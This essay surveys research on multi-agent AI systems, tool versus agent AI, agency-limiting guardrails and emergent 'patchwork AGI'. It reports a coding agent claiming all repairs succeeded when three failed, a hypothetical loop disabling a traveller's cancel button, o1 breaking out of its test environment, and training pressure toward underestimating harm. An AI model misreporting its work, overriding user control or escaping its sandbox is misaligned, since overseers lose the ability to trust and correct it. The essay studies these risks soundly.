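Most experiments so far compare a team of AI agents with a single agent. The comparison is fair only if both use the same amount of computation, because four agents that use four times as much will usually do better even if they never communicate. Researchers have found large gains, large losses and, fairly often, almost no difference.

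### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply put their answers together. In a centralised team, one agent handed out the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so the agents in a team had to share the steps that a single agent could use alone.

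| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
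| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because it divides easily into separate tasks. To assess a merger, one agent can follow the news, another can read the companies' official filings, and a third can examine their operations. A coordinator then combines the findings. A single agent worked through such sources one at a time and covered less.

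In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to craft an item from materials. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, arranged six blocks and crafted it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the list of materials to another, although both jobs took little effort. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between the agents used up budget that the team needed for reasoning.

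When agents divide the work, they also divide the information. A single agent has everything it has read in one record, while a team member sees only the part of its teammates' information that they put in their messages. But one agent with many jobs may mix them up. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that as an agent gets more skills to choose from, its performance depends on how easily it confuses one with another. Giving each agent a short list of skills might avoid that. However, Kim and colleagues found that coordination tended to be a bigger drawback on tasks with many tools. They attributed this to each team member having too little budget left to use the tools well.

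They also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. The rule is loose, though, because decentralised teams still did slightly better at office work, where single agents succeeded well over 45% of the time. The statistical model behind the rule correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. For software repair and command-line work, each configuration covered just 20 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

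### Sharing work through a common store

A team can also fail because its members have too much to read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleMAS, a system in which agents communicate only through a shared store. An agent can publish finished work to the store, search it, or open a particular message. Each search returns a fixed maximum number of results, ranked by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them. The amount an agent reads per search therefore stays the same as the team grows.

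The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, and enlarged the team from one agent to 16. The score rose from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research and from 24.0% to 56.0% on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The researchers also planted 20 contradictions in software manuals for the agents to find. One agent found 4.1% of them, and 128 agents found 50.9%.

Two rival designs did not exceed 7% on the contradictions at any size. In one of them, every agent reads what all the others produce. Going from two agents to 16 raised that design's token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per web-research question, while its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

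The rising scores overstate what the agents gained from one another. On three of the four tasks, a team gets credit if any member finds the right answer. If every attempt at a problem had an independent 30% chance of success, a team of four would score 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% without sharing anything. The search for contradictions does not penalise wrong reports, which also favours larger teams. Comparing teams of the same size is more informative.

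| Four agents | Web research | Proofs | Software repair | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |
| A private store for each agent | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| A shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |

Letting agents read one another's work added between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. On three of the tasks, some of the remaining gain came from letting each agent search a record of its own work, which a single agent could also do.

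Qi and colleagues also traced where the correct web-research answers came from. With two agents, 9% of these answers relied on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. With eight agents, 24% did. Such answers combine the work of more than one agent, but any of the agents could have found and read the key document.

### Teams with specialised roles

Giving the agents different jobs does not reliably help either. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of using language models to repair 19 security flaws in Java programs. One of the four was a team with separate agents for finding the relevant code, diagnosing the cause, planning the repair, writing it, testing it and learning from failures.

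| System | Repairs with GPT-5 | Repairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Team with specialised roles | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | Not tested | 16 |

Dividing the work in the same way led to one more repair with one model and five fewer with the other. With only 19 flaws, a difference of one could easily be luck. Claude Code, which was not designed specifically for repairing security flaws, did best, though it used many more tokens. It reported success on all 19, but three of its repairs had failed, which the researchers discovered only by running the full tests themselves.

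One of those failures was a loop that could run forever. Claude Code stopped checking too soon, while the GPT-5 team repaired the flaw correctly. Someone who ran several systems and kept whichever repair passed the tests would therefore have fixed more flaws than any one system did. This gain comes from the variety of the systems and doesn't require them to communicate.

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the small research problem of improving a program that trains a language model. The system kept a change only if it reduced the trained model's prediction error. In one arrangement, three subagents proposed changes separately, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful changes when there was more than one. In the other, agents specialising in architecture, optimisation and memory use took turns editing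 the same program before it was tested.

A single agent made some early progress and then stalled. In 50 rounds, with five minutes for each training run, the subagents made seven improvements and the specialists made three. The subagents mostly repeated one kind of change, such as narrowing the same part of the network. The specialists changed several related settings at once, but their programs broke more often because one specialist's edit could conflict with another's.

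However, the budgets weren't equal. The five-minute limit applied to each training run, and in each round the three subagents could use three runs, plus a fourth for a merged version, while the single agent had one. The subagents made seven improvements in up to about 150 runs, which is no better a rate than the single agent's three in about 50, so they may have done better mainly because they had more tries.

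### A million steps without an error

Repeated tries help much more when a task is long and a single mistake ruins it. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps, its chance of getting all 1,000 steps of a task right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Now suppose that three independent attempts vote on each step. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

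3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of 1,000 correct steps is then about 0.9997^1000, or 74%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. A larger disk may never go on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

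Their system, MAKER, makes fresh calls to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system collects answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

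1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting works best on small steps because separate attempts are then likely to agree. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each move, almost no answer would be entirely correct. The paper's formula implies that solving the puzzle that way would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

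All of this depends on the attempts making different mistakes. In the next table, each attempt still has a 1% error rate, but some of the errors have a common cause that makes every attempt at a step wrong.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Chance of 1,000 correct steps, three attempts each | Chance with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | Almost 100% |
| One tenth | 29% | 37% |
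| Half | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| All | 0.004% | 0.004% |

When half the errors are shared, even an unlimited number of votes leaves less than a 1% chance of success. To improve the odds, someone has to remove the cause of the shared errors, perhaps by rewording the question or using a different model.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors before the main run by trying 10,000 sampled steps twice. No step went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Such answers often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them reduced the shared errors, although one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

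MAKER completed a task that one long run of the same model could not. The researchers had put the strategy in every prompt, and the model could already carry out nearly any single move, so the system gained only endurance. The paper also reports promising early results on multiplying large numbers from a version that breaks up a problem for itself. Breaking up the problem is closer to a new ability, since the system has to find the steps as well as carry them out.

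### Must specialists outperform a single learner?

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, give a mathematical argument that a well-designed system of specialists must outperform a single learner once the tasks are varied enough. The paper has no experiments of its own. If the argument is right, companies have a commercial reason to build general systems from narrow parts.

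Its first argument is that a model that does several tasks has to compromise between them. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and its error is (θ − 1)² on one task and (θ + 1)² on another. A specialist in the first task has no error at θ = 1, and a specialist in the second has none at θ = −1. A model that does both has the lowest total error at θ = 0, where its error is 1 on each task. Liao and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of parameters, assuming that the error rises in every direction around each specialist's best setting, like the sides of a bowl.

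But the two specialists have two adjustable parameters between them. If the single model also has two, it can use one for each task, and the conflict disappears. Large neural networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, and the paper's second argument assumes such a model. One setting of that model's parameters can fit the training examples for every task at once.

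The second argument is that a single learner covering all the tasks can need far more data than a specialist covering one. The number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions, which is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. A learner with no other information needs about ε^(−D) examples to reduce its error to ε in D dimensions. Suppose the tasks together span 20 dimensions, but each one varies in only five. For an error of 0.1, the single learner needs about 10^20 examples, while each specialist needs about 10^5.

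In these figures, the single learner has to study all the empty space between the tasks. A very simple learner could avoid that by finding the most similar example it has seen and copying its answer. For a medical question, the most similar example will normally be another medical question. This learner would therefore also need about 10^5 examples per task, without being told where one task ends and the next begins. Specialists do need that information, because something has to send each question to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues analyse the errors this routing could cause, but they assume in their main comparison that these errors are negligible.

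Real tasks also have a good deal in common. Learning English helps a model with both medicine and law, but separate specialists each have to learn it from their own share of the data. For *K* tasks that share a fraction γ of their structure, the paper says the data needed by the specialists, divided by the data needed by the single learner, is proportional to

K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

where *d* is the number of dimensions in one task. With ten tasks and the numbers above, and leaving out unknown constants, this equals 10^5 × 10^(−15(1 − γ)). It is greater than 1 when γ is above two thirds, so with that much overlap the specialists need more data than the single learner. Liao and colleagues say their advantage survives any overlap short of complete. By their formula, that is true only as the permitted error approaches zero.

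A single network can also divide its work internally, as mixture-of-experts models already do. Liao and colleagues treat these models as a simple case of their theory. The mathematics may therefore be a reason to specialise, but it isn't much of a reason to build separate agents. The paper attributes the failures of real teams to poor design, which makes its central claim hard to test, since anyone can blame a team's loss on its design.

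### General parts and narrow parts

The components in these experiments were all general models, which is a more important weakness here than the unequal budgets. In the patching study, the agent that diagnosed flaws and the agent that wrote repairs used the same model with different instructions, so new prompts could have swapped their jobs. The ScaleMAS agents didn't even have different roles. When such a team does well, the likely reasons are better organisation, more attempts or a more useful record of past work. Such results are therefore weak evidence about combining models that lack particular abilities.

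MAKER used a general model for every call, so its success is not evidence that a million models able only to move disks could together do an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that very small steps could make AI safer because people could restrict and inspect the information each call receives, but this would limit only the interface, not the model's abilities.

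There is better evidence for one simple case. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on data with some biology filtered out, but they could use that biology when the prompt supplied it.

The result is harder to predict when no part has the missing ability. Suppose one program translates French into English and another translates English into Japanese. Neither can translate French into Japanese, but together they could probably translate a recipe. They would probably fail with a French pun, because the joke would be lost in the English version, which is all the second program receives. Whether the pair gains the ability depends on how much of the meaning the English version preserves. Deliberate misuse raises a similar problem, because a set of requests can be unsafe even when each one is safe.

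### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would combine parts that have been shown to lack an ability, then test whether the combined system has it. Researchers could choose a harmless ability, such as judging whether a medical trial supports its conclusion. They would train one model on text without statistics and another on text without medicine. The first might be able to describe what a drug does but not judge whether a result could be due to chance, and the second would have the opposite problem.

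The researchers would then have to show that neither model could do the task alone. A poor score on one test wouldn't be enough, since a different prompt or a longer attempt might reveal the ability. They should give each model the whole system's budget, including repeated attempts and voting. They could also briefly retrain copies of each model on related material. If the ability returned almost at once, they would have hidden it rather than removed it.

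The program that connects the models must not supply the answer either. MAKER's prompts contained the strategy for the puzzle, which was reasonable for a test of endurance but would spoil this test. The researchers should finalize the connecting program before they see the test questions. They should also run it with two copies of the same narrow model. If that version succeeds, either the program supplied the missing ability or the model already had it.

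With 400 new questions and four possible answers to each, guessing would score about 25%, give or take two percentage points. If each model alone stayed near that level and the pair reached 35%, luck would be very unlikely to explain the pair's score. The pair would have to give one answer to each question, so that the researchers didn't count a success whenever either model was right. Comparing the pair with a general model that had both kinds of training would show how much of the full ability the pair had recovered.

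Some questions should be easy to split between the two models, and others should require both subjects at once. Checking a percentage needs only the statistical model, but deciding whether it matters that patients dropped out because of side effects takes both subjects, much like the pun. The researchers could also vary what passes between the models, from free conversation to a few numbers to a single yes or no. If the pair succeeded with conversation but failed with numbers, a developer could keep the two models connected and restrict their messages.

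One failure wouldn't show that the limit was safe in general. Larger models might give each other better explanations, or infer more from partial ones. Filtering also had more effect on larger models in the earlier studies, so with increasing size, the separate parts might become weaker relative to a general model while the pair became better at cooperating. So the researchers would need to repeat the test at several sizes, and again whenever someone found a better way to connect the parts.

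## Does a non-agent become an agent once it is built into a larger system?

Joining two models may supply knowledge that each one lacks, and a few lines of ordinary code can give the system a goal even when the model the code calls, such as Scientist AI's predictor, has none.

### A predictor in a loop

This program uses such a predictor to get a traveller to Lyon:

```
goal = "the traveller is in Lyon by noon"
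record = empty list

repeat until the traveller is in Lyon or noon has passed:
    for each action in allowed_actions:
        score[action] = predictor(goal, given record and action)
    best = the action with the highest score
    result = carry_out(best)
    add best and result to record
```

At first, the predictor might return 0.8 for buying a train ticket, 0.6 for booking a coach and 0.1 for waiting, so the program buys the train ticket. If the railway replies that the train isn't running, the reply goes into the record, the train's score falls, and the program books the coach. The system pursues a goal and adapts to setbacks, but the predictor still only estimates probabilities. If someone changed the program to choose the action with the lowest score, the predictor would return the same numbers from the same record, but the system would try to keep the traveller out of Lyon.

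*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a loop of this kind to distinguish an agent from a model that simply answers a prompt. By that definition the Lyon program is an agent, although its main component isn't. The definition also covers chess engines and self-driving cars, so classifying a system as an agent gives little information about how dangerous it is.

Most agents now on sale are arranged differently, because the language model itself decides what to do next.

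| | Predictor in a loop | Typical language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A line of code | A written instruction that the model interprets |
| Choice of action | The "highest score" line | Inside the model, which writes the next action |
| Memory | The record | Text and files that the scaffold supplies |
| Affordances | The allowed actions and the code that carries them out | Tools that the scaffold connects |

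Whoever writes the loop controls everything in the middle column, and the predictor's designers control only the predictor. If they run it on their own servers, they can refuse to answer some questions, limit how many each customer asks, or watch for the repetitive questions that a loop produces. They can't do any of this if they publish the weights.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about such a program by email, before anyone could build a useful one. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a general AI that, like Google Maps, would score the possible actions and report the best one, leaving a person to decide what to do. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, asked whether it would be trivial to add a "master function" that used the AI's predictions to maximise some quantity. His example was a program that would repeatedly query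 the AI about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He was unsure because a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a person with money and a body. He also thought connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though robotaxis now do something close to that.

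Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued for building AI as a tool rather than an agent. In his account, both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky expected that they could build a very capable AI that doesn't act on its calculations. Such a tool would have no goal that deception could serve. If it needed more data, it would recommend collecting some.

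Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, and that security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the organisation he was criticising, which worked on safe goals. But he thereby concedes that a tool stays a tool only while someone prevents people from adding the last step that makes it an agent.

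Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at that organisation, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the calculation itself was not as harmless as it sounded. In Karnofsky's sketch, the program scored every possible action, but no real program can do that. With 20 choices at each of ten steps, there are already about ten trillion plans (20^10). A planner therefore needs some way to decide which plans to consider, and its answer depends on that method as well as on the stated goal.

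Displaying the answer is also hard. Yudkowsky imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People could not check that the protein would fold as predicted. If the designers required plans that people could understand, the program would have to choose its output partly for its effect on the reader, and output chosen that way could mislead. He concluded that "Just make suggestions" does not yet specify a design.

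*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Someone who asks for the best plan usually wants it to make good use of the available resources, which include the AI, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The word "want" in the title is an overstatement, because the tool would only be reporting which plan scores highest, but a person who trusted the report might well follow that plan.

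### Gwern's economic and technical arguments

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tool AIs. The economic reason is that a person who approves every action becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 60 times faster, the job takes 11 minutes instead of 70, which is only about six times faster. No further improvement to the AI can bring the job below ten minutes, so a company has more to gain from removing the person as the AI gets better.

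People who check a program's choices can also end up making the results worse. Gwern describes chess contests in which people picked among moves suggested by programs. For years the people helped a great deal, but from about 2007 their teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

The technical argument is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, because it can seek out the information it needs. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that learns only from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the melting point to within about a degree. A system that picks each temperature needs only ten, because it can start at 500, then try 250 or 750, and halve the range each time. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting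 the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. That is true, but the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, as Gwern acknowledges.

A more serious weakness is that many of the essay's "actions" take place inside a computation, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which example to study next. A system can benefit from those choices without trying to bring about anything in the world. Bengio and colleagues would allow choices of the first kind but not attempts to influence the world. For example, they would let a learned component choose which database to search, as long as training rewards it for more accurate predictions and not for what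 people do with them. The technical argument is therefore a good reason to let AI systems choose what to compute and look up, but a weaker reason to give them goals.

### What happened when people built the loop

Since 2023, developers have built many agents by putting language models into scaffolds, and these agents have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Most of the tasks involve software.

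| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The January and March figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra's middle estimate for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

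The individual figures are rough. METR had few very long tasks, so its range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

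Even so, the trend settles part of the 2011 argument. Tallinn was right that people could easily run a capable model in a loop, and Karnofsky badly underestimated how many would want to. Yudkowsky was right that most software would act without asking. He had also said that nobody knew how to make a tool understand what its user wants, and language models turned out to be good at that.

But a loop is useless without a capable model inside it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a scaffold as necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent. In experiments on unfamiliar puzzle environments, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found signs that stronger models increasingly work out procedures for themselves, so that the developer's scaffolding matters less.

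Gwern's economic argument has held up well. Companies sell agents because customers want finished work. People have kept a larger role in work where no program can check the answer. Faisal reports that the same leading models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement.

The evidence for the technical argument is more mixed. Language models learned most of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, without taking any actions. But reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, since the two predicted text about equally well.

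Today's agents are poor evidence about Scientist AI because their developers trained the underlying models on the results of actions. Nobody yet knows how well a pure predictor would perform in the same agent loop.

Scaffolds can also make a model behave more or less safely. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent, because its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites research in which training a model to behave well in conversation did not stop it from misbehaving as an agent. It also cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who searched automatically for safer arrangements of several models and improved safety by 79.4%.

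### A goal that anyone can read

LawZero accepts that people may build agents around its predictor, and Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude" this. They plan to put whatever agency a system needs into explicit, audited code, and to have the guardrail check each action before the code carries it out. The agent would also need a cautious fallback for when the guardrail rejects an action.

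This is only an outline, and the paper lists safety cases for such agents as future work. The arrangement still has advantages over an agent whose goals are in its weights. Anyone can read or change the Lyon program's goal, or stop the loop between steps, and the predictor has no goal of keeping the loop running. Testers have to infer an ordinary trained agent's goals from its behaviour, which may change when the agent recognises a test.

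A goal that everyone can read may still lead to harm. Suppose the Lyon program is allowed to change the traveller's account settings. The predictor estimates a 90% chance of arriving by noon if the traveller can still cancel the trip, and 93% if the program first disables the cancel button. Both estimates are unbiased. The program picks the higher score and disables the button, although nobody gave it the goal of resisting control and the predictor has no such hidden goal. The guardrail can prevent this only if its designers counted the loss of the button as a harm.

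The guardrail is harder to use on long tasks, where many small risks can add up to a large one. To limit the total, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a risk allowance among a system's outputs. If the allowance for a whole task is a rise of 1 in the log-odds of harm, split evenly over 1,000 steps, each step may add 0.001. A step that raised the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.001002 would exceed that limit. The predictor would need extraordinary precision to tell those two probabilities apart, and a guardrail that allowed for the predictor's errors might block nearly everything.

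Part of the goal may also lie outside the readable code. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a planner can't score every possible action, so another model would have to propose a few. If that model tends to leave out cautious options, the code will work as written but choose from a poor set of options. And if stronger models do increasingly devise their own procedures, auditors who read the developer's code will see less of what determines an agent's behaviour.

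### Training the assembled system on its results

So far, the predictor in the loop has stayed fixed. A company that runs thousands of trips to Lyon will have records of which ones succeeded, and will be tempted to train the predictor on them.

Suppose its guardrail blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of serious harm, and the company retrains the predictor by rewarding it whenever a traveller arrives on time. For some trips, an accurate estimate of 3% blocks the only route that would work, so the predictor gets no reward. An estimate of 1.9% lets the trip go ahead and usually earns a reward. Over many trips, training favours predictors that underestimate harm, which moves part of the goal from the code into the weights, although no one intended or programmed this.

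Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover a predictor trained on the results of its own interactions, and that such training brings back the pressure their design was meant to exclude. A company could keep the predictor fixed and improve only the code, so that the goal would stay in the code, where people can look for it. But if a program makes thousands of automatic changes to the code, people may no longer be able to follow it.

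*SIA* (2026) describes a self-improving system that changes both the scaffold and the weights of an open model, using a grader program to calculate a reward for each task. This is a sensible way to get a better agent, but it also means that nobody can locate the goal in one part of the system.

It is less clear how often such training produces hidden goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of a hidden goal, since o1 was still working on the task it had been given. But an agent that gets past obstacles its developers never meant it to pass could be dangerous even with the goal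 they chose.

LawZero's safeguard therefore depends on companies declining to train on some of their most useful data. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much less capable their models might be without it.

### Does less agency mean more safety?

Some alignment researchers reason that the main arguments for AI danger depend on strongly agentic systems, so making a system less agentic should make it safer if nothing else changes. Others reply that advanced AI could go wrong in many unrelated ways, and that only a few designs may be safe, some of which could be highly agentic. On that view, making an unsafe design less agentic may just produce a different unsafe design.

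The first position seems right about an AI acting against its operator, since a system that can't pursue goals can't pursue the goal of opposing its operator, but it doesn't cover misuse. Karnofsky himself told Tallinn that his tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about someone connecting it to a loop.

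*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency directly, so that regulators can limit it without limiting intelligence. The paper divides agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how far it pursues a goal despite obstacles).

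Their method looks inside the model. Researchers would record a model's internal activity during many tasks that bring out, say, persistence, and train a probe, a simple formula that reads the degree of persistence from that activity. The probe also identifies a direction in which the activity shifts as persistence rises. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs should make it more persistent, and subtracting it should make it less so:

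new activity = old activity + α × direction

A controller would adjust α until the probe's reading matched a target between −1 and 1. An agent that helps run a power grid might be set low on rigidity and independence but high on persistence, so that it reliably finishes its work. A research assistant could be set higher on independence.

Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and forbid any system above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Boddy and Joseph think the method would be harder to fool than tests of behaviour, because an agent might choose its outputs strategically. They haven't tested it and say it still needs validation across different agents and uses.

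The Lyon program shows a gap in this proposal, because the program's persistence and independence come from outside the predictor. It persists because of the word "repeat", and it acts independently because its code has no step for getting permission. A probe could correctly find no persistence in the predictor while the system around it tried one route after another until noon. Regulators who wanted to limit agency would also have to examine the scaffold, and the people who write scaffolds are often not the people who train models. A slider also wouldn't help much with a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs it could move the slider back up.

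## Could general intelligence arise from many limited agents that nobody designed as one system?

Someone designs Drexler's services to work together, and someone writes the program that gets a traveller to Lyon. But agents from different companies can also connect without anyone planning the whole system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear this way.

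Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term "patchwork AGI" for a network of agents that can together do any task people can routinely do, though none of the agents is general alone. They give no probability that such a network will arise. They argue that most safety work assumes a single powerful system built by one institution, which leaves the patchwork possibility largely unexamined.

### How a patchwork would form

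In late 2025, a model might answer a doctoral-level physics question and then fail at a trivial task. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolds, so two agents built on the same model may have different strengths. For example, a scaffold tuned for one field can make an agent worse at others. An agent that lacks a skill needed for a task could pass the task to an agent that has it, or split the task among several agents.

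To work together, agents need a common way to communicate. Connecting every pair of 100 agents separately would take 4,950 connections, but with a shared standard each agent needs only one. Two such standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

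Businesses would use the network because most jobs don't need the best models, which are more expensive. Suppose a leading model charges $1 a job, and a specialist charges 10 cents but can do only 900 of a company's 1,000 jobs. Sending everything to the leading model costs $1,000, while using the specialist where possible costs $190. The saving disappears if finding and checking the specialist costs 90 cents a job. Agents will rarely hire one another if such costs stay high, but if the costs fall close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

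### The financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate delegation with four agents that produce a financial report.

| Agent | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the request and divides it up | A search job for B |
| B | Searches the web | Market news and company filings |
| C | Reads the filings | Figures such as revenue and net income |
| D | Runs code on the figures, taking the news into account | An analysis of trends |
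| A | Combines the results | The finished report |

They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no member can. That is true of the agents as they describe them, but B, C and D could all be the same model with different tools. Someone could give A a search engine and a code interpreter, and A could then produce the report alone. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, single agents succeeded at about a third of financial analysis tasks. Teams did much better, but they were improving on an ability that single agents already had.

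The system in the example was also designed, because someone built A to coordinate the others. In an undesigned version, A might buy research from an agent owned by another company, and that agent might pay C and D. A's owner would receive a report without knowing that C and D existed.

### Why the change could be sudden and go unnoticed

A patchwork might improve gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that decides which agent does what. Suppose a task needs ten handovers, and a single bad choice of agent ruins it. Replacing an orchestrator that chooses well 80% of the time with one that chooses well 98% of the time would raise the completion rate from about 11% (0.8^10) to about 82% (0.98^10), even if no agent improved. Tomašev and colleagues add that an automated process might introduce the new orchestrator, or that agents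 might manage without one by buying skills directly from one another.

People might not notice general intelligence emerging from a group of agents, because they usually test one system at a time and each agent would still look limited. There would also be no product launch to alert them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. As with combinations of tools, there are far too many possible groups to test, so monitors would have to watch the groups that actually form, which requires access to records that belong to many companies.

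Some parts of such a system may be people. In the paper's first version, Tomašev and colleagues noted that people could supply legal standing, trusted relationships or a physical body, perhaps without knowing what the work was for. A notary might certify a document and a courier deliver it, each thinking it was an ordinary job. An agent that can pay people can therefore act in the physical world even if its developer denies it robot arms.

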